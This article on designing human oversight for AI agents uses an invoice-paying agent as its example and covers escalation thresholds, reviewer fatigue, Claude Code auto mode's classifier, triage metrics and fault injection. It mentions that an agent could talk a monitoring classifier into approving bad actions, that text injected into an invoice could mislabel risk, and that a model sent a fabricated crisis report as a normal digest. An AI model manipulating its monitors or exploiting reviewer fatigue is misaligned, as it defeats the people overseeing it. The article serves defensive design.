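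The researchers then compared three kinds of summary. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process.

The final study tested an interface that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have failed to detect a modest gain in accuracy. Still, the increase in misplaced confidence is a reason to test a new handover format before relying on it.

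These results also suggest caution about giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, although AWS recommends it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier never sees the agent's explanations, because the agent could talk it into a bad decision. Reviewers will sometimes need the reasoning to understand an odd proposal, so a sensible compromise is to put it behind a link, below the evidence.

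A handover should also suggest a check that could expose the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced silent defects. Participants often missed the defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. Adding up the chairs invoice again would be a generic check, because the total is right no matter who owns the account.

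### Approving out of habit

Reviewers also become less careful when nearly every request is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when there is more to judge.

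In an experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had blocked.

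Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible cause, but testers who click through quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the dangerous commands appeared.

The developer ran this study on its own product and published it to justify making the classifier the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The classifier also can't safely replace every review. Anthropic's published miss rates range from about 6 to 17 percent depending on the test, and *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test, found a much higher rate on deliberately ambiguous requests.

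People did considerably better in an independent experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually let through 96 of 238 such actions, or 40 percent. One likely reason they did better is that over a third of the requests were bad, which gave them more reason to keep reading.

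Another group in Yan's study could set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but participants let through 60 percent of the bad actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about bad actions, they approved most of them. The groups' interfaces differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why this group did worse. Still, a company shouldn't assume that asking a person provides protection if that person usually says yes.

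Someone could also exploit the habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. A criminal might send the invoice company dozens of slightly odd but genuine-looking invoices before the one with the false account.

### The threshold when reviewers miss errors

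The basic escalation threshold, 1 − *R*/*E*, assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share *d*, a review still costs *R* but saves only *d*(1 − *p*)*E* on average. It is worthwhile when

*p* < 1 − *R*/(*dE*).

This assumes that reviewers never reject a correct payment. At 8 dollars per review and 200 dollars per error, the threshold changes as follows:

| Share of errors caught | Threshold | Invoices worth reviewing |
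|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 | Those at 0.95 and 0.70 |
| 60%, as in Yan's per-action group | 0.93 | Those at 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.92 | Those at 0.70 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 0.71 | Those at 0.70, barely |
| 5%, as after 50 prompts | 0.20 | None |

Invoice clerks may do better or worse than the people in these experiments, so the company has to measure how often its own clerks catch errors. If they miss half, reviewing one of the 200 middling invoices saves 0.5 × 0.05 × $200 = $5 on average and costs $8, so those invoices are no longer worth reviewing.

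The total cost is then 7,200 dollars a day:

- Errors among the 900 invoices the company pays without review cost 3,400 dollars.
- Reviewing the 100 doubtful invoices costs 800 dollars.
- The errors that reviewers miss cost 3,000 dollars.

Reviewing the middling invoices as well would raise the total to 7,800. With perfect reviewers, the company would pay 3,800, so improving the reviews could save far more than adjusting the threshold.

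At five minutes each, reviewing 300 invoices a day takes 25 hours, or just over three eight-hour shifts. Reviewing 100 takes just over 8 hours. If the shorter queue gave clerks time to call suppliers, and they caught 80 percent of errors as a result, the daily cost would fall to 5,400 dollars.

At 80 percent, the threshold is 0.95, so by the formula, reviewing the middling invoices is no better or worse than letting them through. But adding 200 cases to the queue could make reviewers rush again, as they did when they missed half the errors. *Oversight Has a Capacity* makes the same point with a reviewer who, on the three-hundredth approval of a routine action, is likely to keep clicking. A builder should therefore set the threshold and the daily number of reviews together.

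### Sorting actions by impact and reversibility

A company can protect its reviewers' attention by reserving approval for actions that could do serious or lasting harm. Beyond the three tiers described earlier, AWS recommends stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, such as approval by several reviewers or through a separate channel. According to the Singapore Consensus, OpenAI's browser agent Operator has a mode that requires the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and it refuses some high-risk tasks.

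For the invoice company, the tiers might be:

| Action | Oversight |
|---|---|
| Look up an order or a delivery | None |
| Pay a small invoice to a known account after all checks pass | List it in a daily report |
| Pay to a new account, or pay a large invoice | One clerk approves |
| Pay a large invoice to a new account | Two people approve |
| Raise the agent's own payment limit | The agent can't do it |

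Code, rather than a model, should assign the risk tier. AWS warns that a model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent could be manipulated into labelling a request as low-risk. For example, an invoice might contain text saying that the finance director has already approved it.

The share of actions that need approval may be small. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 0.8 percent of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible. Claude made that judgement from limited context, though, and about half the calls came from software engineering, where people can undo most changes. A payment agent would make a much higher share of irreversible calls.

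Some heavy users of auto mode also reserve certain actions for human approval. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each call by hand when working on production systems. At two other companies, engineers want to approve anything that Claude sends to other people. These are customer stories on Anthropic's own site, so they show how some satisfied users work, not how well these practices protect them.

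Reviewers often ask to approve a routine action once instead of every time. AWS accepts this if the approval covers a specific action or resource and someone can audit and revoke it. "Pay the cleaning company up to 400 a month to this account until December" is narrow enough, but "always pay this supplier" would still apply if the supplier's bank account changed. The harness also shouldn't create a standing approval just because a clerk has approved many similar requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue.

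### When nobody answers

An escalation needs a deadline, or the case can wait indefinitely if the only reviewer is away. AWS recommends passing the case to a second reviewer when the deadline expires, and falling back to a safe default if nobody responds. The default is usually to block the action.

Blocking payment is safe for most invoices because the company can pay the next day. The reviewer's deadline should be earlier for invoices that are due sooner. Silence should never count as approval, because a criminal could then get a false invoice paid by sending it during a public holiday.

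But doing nothing isn't always safe. Suppose the agent suspects that a transfer scheduled for 5 pm is fraudulent and asks a clerk whether to cancel it. If the clerk doesn't answer in time and the default is to block the agent's proposal, the money goes out. Postponing the transfer is a better default, because the company can still send it tomorrow. The builder should make the default the outcome that is easiest to reverse, which may mean letting the agent act.

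A reviewer's answer can also be out of date by the time it arrives. For example, a clerk may approve the chairs payment on Tuesday after a colleague has already paid it by hand on Monday. The harness should rerun the checks just before it acts, and ask the reviewer again if the amount, the account or the invoice's status has changed.

### A limit on repeated blocks

When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action.

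The limit of 3 catches an agent that repeatedly runs into the same block. The limit of 20 catches one that mixes blocked actions with permitted ones and never gets three blocks in a row. If false alarms are independent, they should rarely trigger either limit. At Anthropic's published false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, an agent would make about 5,000 tool calls before reaching 20 false alarms. In practice, false alarms cluster, and Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

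No human is available to review blocked actions during an unattended run. Anthropic originally ended the run when it reached a limit on blocked actions, but according to the current documentation, Claude skips the blocked action and keeps working. This avoids losing a night's work to a few false alarms, but it also lets an agent continue after 20 blocked actions, which may indicate that something is wrong.

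For payments, a stricter rule seems better. After three blocks on one invoice, the harness could set that invoice aside for a clerk and continue with the others. After 20 blocks in one night, it could stop the run and alert whoever is on duty, because the cause is probably a shared fault or an attack.

### How often agents ask and people interrupt

An agent can also involve a person by asking a question, or the person can interrupt it. Anthropic's autonomy study compared the two in 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

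Claude also classified the reasons. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
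| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | To take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one stop in nine was for approval, so a handover form with only "approve" and "reject" would suit few of these cases. If the agent stops to offer a choice between approaches, the form should list the options and their consequences. If it stops to clarify a vague request, the form should have space for an answer. In 32 percent of interruptions, people supplied context or corrections, which suggests that Claude often failed to ask when it should have. HiL-Bench (Trinh et al.) also found low question rates.

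As users gained experience, they let Claude run without any approvals more often, from about 20 percent of sessions among newer users to over 40 percent after 750 sessions. They also interrupted it more, in about 9 percent of turns, up from 5 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks.

The data cover late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so Claude may now ask less often. The results also come from programmers who could watch the agent work. Nobody watches the invoice agent process 1,000 invoices a day, and a clerk can't interrupt a payment that goes out within seconds. The harness therefore has to start the handover itself, before payment.

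## Measuring whether triage works

If triage fails to hand over a case that needs a clerk, no clerk has a reason to look at it. The company therefore has to measure how often this happens. The basic tool is a table that compares the verdicts triage assigned with the verdicts it should have assigned.

Suppose a careful clerk with access to every record works out the right verdict for one output on each of a day's 1,000 invoices. The counts here are invented:

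| Right verdict | Assigned noise | Assigned needs more data | Assigned needs a human | Assigned safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 45 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| Needs more data | 2 | 80 | 6 | 2 | 90 |
| Needs a human | 3 | 5 | 48 | 4 | 60 |
| Safe to proceed | 0 | 13 | 94 | 693 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 100 | 150 | 700 | 1,000 |

The main errors are:

- **Missed escalations:** 12 of the 60 outputs that needed a person got another verdict (3 + 5 + 4).
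- **Needless escalations:** 102 of the 150 outputs that went to a clerk didn't need one (2 + 6 + 94).
- **Wrong dismissals:** 5 of the 50 outputs that triage discarded mattered (2 + 3).
- **Wrong requests for data:** 20 of the 100 requests were for outputs that needed something else (2 + 5 + 13).
- **Wrong payments:** 7 of the 700 outputs marked safe weren't (1 + 2 + 4).

Some outputs count twice. The three that triage discarded although they needed a person are both missed escalations and wrong dismissals.

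An escalation that turns out to be unnecessary was often still a good decision. At the company's threshold of 0.96, clerks review invoices that are 95 percent likely to be right, and they find no errors in about 19 out of 20 of them.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Triage got 866 of the 1,000 verdicts right, an accuracy of 86.6 percent. A step that marked everything safe would be 80 percent accurate but would miss every unsafe case.

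Higher accuracy can cost the company money. Suppose a new version pays 80 outputs a day that the old version would have sent to clerks. Of these, 50 are safe to pay and 30 need a person. Accuracy rises to 88.6 percent and the company saves 640 dollars a day in reviews, but it loses 6,000 dollars a day if all 30 become wrong payments.

Weighting each error by its cost avoids this problem. The table below assumes that a wrong dismissal costs 40 dollars in late fees and clerks' time, and that a wrong request for data costs only the lookup:

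| Error | Number | Cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | 7 | $200 | $1,400 |
| Needless escalation | 102 | $8 | $816 |
| Wrong dismissal | 5 | $40 | $200 |
| Wrong request for data | 20 | $0.50 | $10 |

Wrong payments are 5 percent of the errors but 58 percent of the cost. HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions with Ask-F1, which doesn't reflect this kind of difference because it weights precision and recall equally, regardless of how serious the consequences of a missed question are.

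### What trauma care tolerates

Ambulance services have long accepted many needless escalations to miss fewer serious cases. A crew has to decide whether an injured patient needs a specialised trauma centre or can go to an ordinary hospital. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) defines under-triage as the share of seriously injured patients who go to a hospital that isn't a trauma centre. Over-triage is the share of patients with minor or moderate injuries who go to a trauma centre. The targets are at most 5 percent under-triage and 35 percent over-triage, because under-triage is associated with more deaths, while over-triage mainly wastes resources.

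Real systems tend to meet the over-triage target but miss the under-triage target. A systematic review cited by Newgard and colleagues found over-triage rates of 12 to 31 percent and under-triage rates of 14 to 34 percent.

The 5 and 35 percent figures are still the usual benchmarks, but they may not be formal requirements. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022, revised July 2025) tells trauma centres to review the over- and under-triage rates of their trauma team activations, but that standard gives no limit. The college's *VRC 2022 Standards Q&As* says centres should use the 2022 standards independently of earlier editions.

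Researchers also quote different limits for over-triage. *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark* says the college accepts over-triage of 25 to 50 percent. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* cites a Dutch under-triage limit of 10 percent and says that no inclusive trauma system meets the Dutch or the American limit while keeping over-triage acceptable.

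A target for missed cases also needs to specify its denominator. *Trauma team activation and triage of severely injured patients*, a study of a Stockholm hospital, explains that Swedish guidelines divide the missed cases by all severely injured patients, while the American College of Surgeons divides them by all patients who didn't trigger the highest level of response. For the invoice agent, the Swedish method gives 12/60, or 20 percent, and the American method gives 12/850, or 1.4 percent. Only the second is within a 5 percent limit. Dividing by the cases that needed a person is better for agents, because easy cases then don't lower the miss rate.

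*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* set limits on error rates before analysing any results: under 5 percent for urgent under-triage, under 15 percent for non-urgent under-triage, and under 30 percent for over-triage. The invoice company can also set limits in advance, but it shouldn't copy these numbers, because its mistakes have different consequences. It could set a stricter limit for missed changes of bank account than for missed payment reminders.

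### Error rate against coverage

An error table describes triage at one escalation threshold. To compare thresholds, a builder can plot the error rate against coverage, which is the share of cases the system handles without a person. The error rate is calculated only on those cases, and each threshold gives one point. Lowering the required probability of being right, for example from 0.96 to 0.90, increases coverage and usually raises the error rate.

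Here are three points for the three groups of invoices described earlier, along with a new triage step that ranks the same invoices differently. Clerks review every invoice the agent doesn't pay on its own, and the costs assume that they catch every error:

| Coverage | Errors, current step | Daily cost | Errors, new step | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 (1.0%) | $3,800 | 10 (1.4%) | $4,400 |
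| 90% | 17 (1.9%) | $4,200 | 14 (1.6%) | $3,600 |
| 100% | 47 (4.7%) | $9,400 | 47 (4.7%) | $9,400 |

The two curves meet at full coverage, because triage then lets everything through and only the agent's own accuracy matters. If one curve were lower everywhere else, that step would be better at any cost ratio. These curves cross, so the builder has to compare costs. With coverage *c* and error rate *e* among the cases handled without a person, the average cost per case is

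*R*(1 − *c*) + *Ece*,

where *R* is again the cost of a review and *E* the cost of an error. A comparison at 70 percent coverage alone would favour the current step, but the new step is cheaper overall because it can safely pay 900 invoices.

The curves also depend on how common faults are. Dip and colleagues found that SilentGuard had the lowest error rate when up to a quarter of runs were faulty, but when half were faulty, a version that repaired counts had a slightly lower rate. A builder should therefore plot the curves using a realistic mix of cases.

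### Sampling the cases nobody reads

Clerks label escalated cases as part of their work, and when requested data arrives, it often shows whether the request was right. Outputs marked safe or noise get no such check. Complaints reveal some of the errors, but they reveal some kinds more often than others. A supplier whose invoice the harness discarded will ask for its money, while one that the company paid twice may keep quiet.

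Hospitals have the same difficulty. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* reports that in 2023, 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients (24 percent) had no trauma team to receive them on arrival. It compares only hospitals that systematically searched for such patients. A hospital that didn't search could look better just because it had found fewer of its mistakes.

The remedy is to have a person check a random sample of both groups. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance that *n* random cases contain no errors is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

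*e* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3/*n*.

With 300 clean cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1 percent, so there could still be 7 wrong payments a day among the 700 safe invoices, at a cost of 1,400 dollars. Reviewing all of these invoices would become worthwhile at an error rate of 4 percent. The audit shows that the rate is probably well below that, which is enough to justify paying them without review.

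Checking ten safe invoices a day for 30 days costs 2,400 dollars. Reducing the upper limit on the error rate to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 cases without an error and cost 24,000 dollars, so it makes sense only where errors are very expensive. If the sample of 300 contains one error, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent.

The noise group is much smaller, so the company may want to check a larger share of it. Suppose a clerk checks 10 of the 700 safe outputs and 10 of the 50 noise outputs each day. Each error found in the safe sample represents about 70 errors, and each one in the noise sample represents about 5. If the clerk finds 3 errors in the safe sample and 30 in the noise sample over 30 days, the estimated totals are 210 and 150. Together, those 360 errors are 1.6 percent of the month's 22,500 safe and noise outputs. Dividing the 33 errors found by the 600 outputs checked would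 overstate the rate at 5.5 percent.

### Planting faults before deployment

Random audits are poor at finding rare faults. If a criminal sends one false invoice for every 20,000 genuine ones, a sample of 300 has about a 1.5 percent chance of including a false one. A new system also has no cases to audit yet.

Fault injection solves both problems by planting known faults in a test copy of the system. Because the builder knows the fault, each test can have a right verdict, a right next step and a required entry in the record:

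| Planted fault | Right verdict | Right next step | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order database times out once | Noise | Retry | Both attempts |
| The database ignores the supplier filter | Needs more data | Withhold the count and query another way | The failed count test |
| The invoice arrives a second time | Noise | Discard | The number of the paid invoice |
| The bank account is new | Needs a human | Hold the payment and ask a clerk | The open question and the clerk's answer |
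| The bank sends the money, but its confirmation is lost | Needs more data | Check the account before any new payment | The payment token and the unresolved transfer |
| The agent's access to a file is refused | Needs a human | Escalate, without trying other credentials | The refusal and who can grant access |
| None | Safe to proceed | Pay | The checks that passed |

A test should pass only if all three parts are right. If a library silently retries the timed-out call, the invoice may go through correctly, but the record won't contain the first attempt. The last row is needed because a triage step that escalated everything would handle many of the faults well.

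The test also has to confirm that the fault occurred. In RetryRealistic, Kaynar and colleagues found that the agent never made the targeted call in 118 of 2,100 runs. Counting such runs as successes would overstate how well triage handles the fault.

Planted faults cover only the failures their author thought of. SilentGuard let through far more wrong answers on faults that its designers wrote after freezing the code than on earlier ones. Someone other than the builder should therefore write some of the faults, and the builder shouldn't see them until the system is finished.

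The same method can show whether a check runs at all. In a personal assistant operated by Wu, 67 automatic checks passed for months because a mislabelled field made each one run an empty piece of code. Wu discovered this only after deliberately breaking a rule that a new check was supposed to enforce and seeing the check still pass.

### Eight weeks of silent failures in one agent

Wu's study is a rare look at how failures are discovered in a working system, an assistant that has run continuously on a single Mac since March 2026. It handles about 40 scheduled jobs, uses models from eight providers, and sends its owner messages and daily digests. At the end of the study it had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of the code) and 827 governance checks (tests of whether the whole system follows its rules).

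Wu analysed 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June in which something failed while every automatic indicator looked healthy. These failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days.

In one incident, a logging mistake put error messages into a file that the model read for news. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the assistant sent it to the owner as a normal digest. In the longest failure, macOS blocked a backup. It also blocked the tools used to investigate the problem, so they returned empty results, which were recorded as normal in the diagnosis.

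A person reading the assistant's output found roughly 70 percent of the silent failures. Typical clues were a digest that seemed shallow or a message that hadn't arrived. The owner eventually set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user, with no coding allowed. The invoice company could similarly have a clerk read a few payment notices and supplier emails each week before looking at the dashboard.

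Wu also examined whether the governance checks could have caught the first 15 incidents beforehand. The checks would have fully caught none of the 15 and given a partial warning for two. In 12 cases, they didn't cover that kind of problem. Checks added afterwards blocked 13 of the 15 from recurring, counting cases where the protection was only partial.

The zero is weaker evidence against the checks than it seems, because the study included only incidents that the automatic indicators had missed and so excluded failures that the checks caught early. The 87 percent is also partly a judgement about what the new checks would stop. It is reasonable to conclude that checks built from past failures are good at preventing repeats, but that finding new kinds of failure requires another method.

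The study covers one system, and that system's operator conducted it. Wu and Claude classified the incidents without independent graders, and Claude also helped build the system and draft the paper. The share found by reading may reflect an unusually attentive owner, and the data omit failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study. The 70 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about other systems, especially an invoice agent whose output nobody reads every day.

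### Who should grade the verdicts

The clerk who handled a case is a convenient grader, but may tend to agree with a verdict already on the screen. A second clerk who sees the invoice and the records but not the verdict gives a fairer label. The builder shouldn't be the only grader, because they may repeat the assumptions behind the rules they designed.

Two people should grade some of the same cases to show how far the labels can be trusted. Simple agreement has the same weakness as simple accuracy. Suppose two clerks each mark 90 of 100 outputs safe and 10 as needing a human, and they agree on 86. If they had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

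κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The clerks' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They agree on only 3 of the cases that either would escalate, so the company needs clearer instructions before it can measure missed escalations.

Questions with a factual answer are easier to grade. The judge models that Kaynar and colleagues compared agreed much more on final answers (kappa 0.91) than on the agent's behaviour (0.58). The company should ask "Did this account belong to the supplier?" instead of "Did the agent behave carefully?" wherever it can. Some answers arrive late, such as when closing the accounts reveals a duplicate payment, so it's worth updating old grades.

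### When to test again

A change of model requires the most testing. The 300 clean cases from the old model are weak evidence about the new one, so the builder should rerun every planted fault, start a new audit, and send more cases to clerks until the results are in. The builder should do the same after changing the agent's prompt, because a few words can greatly change how often an agent asks for help. After changing one tool, the builder can begin with the faults that involve it, then run some complete invoices in case the change affects later steps.

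Testing a new threshold usually requires no new runs. If the company has stored each case's estimated probability and grade, it can calculate how the threshold would have performed on those cases. The graded sample has to include cases on both sides of the new threshold, which is another reason to audit invoices that the agent paid without review.

When only the triage step changes, the builder can run the old and new versions on the same outputs while the agent still acts on the old version's decisions. The builder then needs to grade only the cases where the two differ to see which is better. If they differ on 60 of 1,000 invoices, grading those costs $480 instead of $8,000.

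Some changes come without warning, such as a supplier's new invoice layout or an update to an outside service. The daily random sample should therefore continue even when the company has changed nothing itself.

The next test should also include every confirmed failure as a planted fault. Wu fixed a missing line of code in one program, and two days later an automated edit introduced the same fault in eight others. The study recorded no recurrences of failures whose lessons had become automatic checks across the whole codebase, though it covered only a few months of operation.
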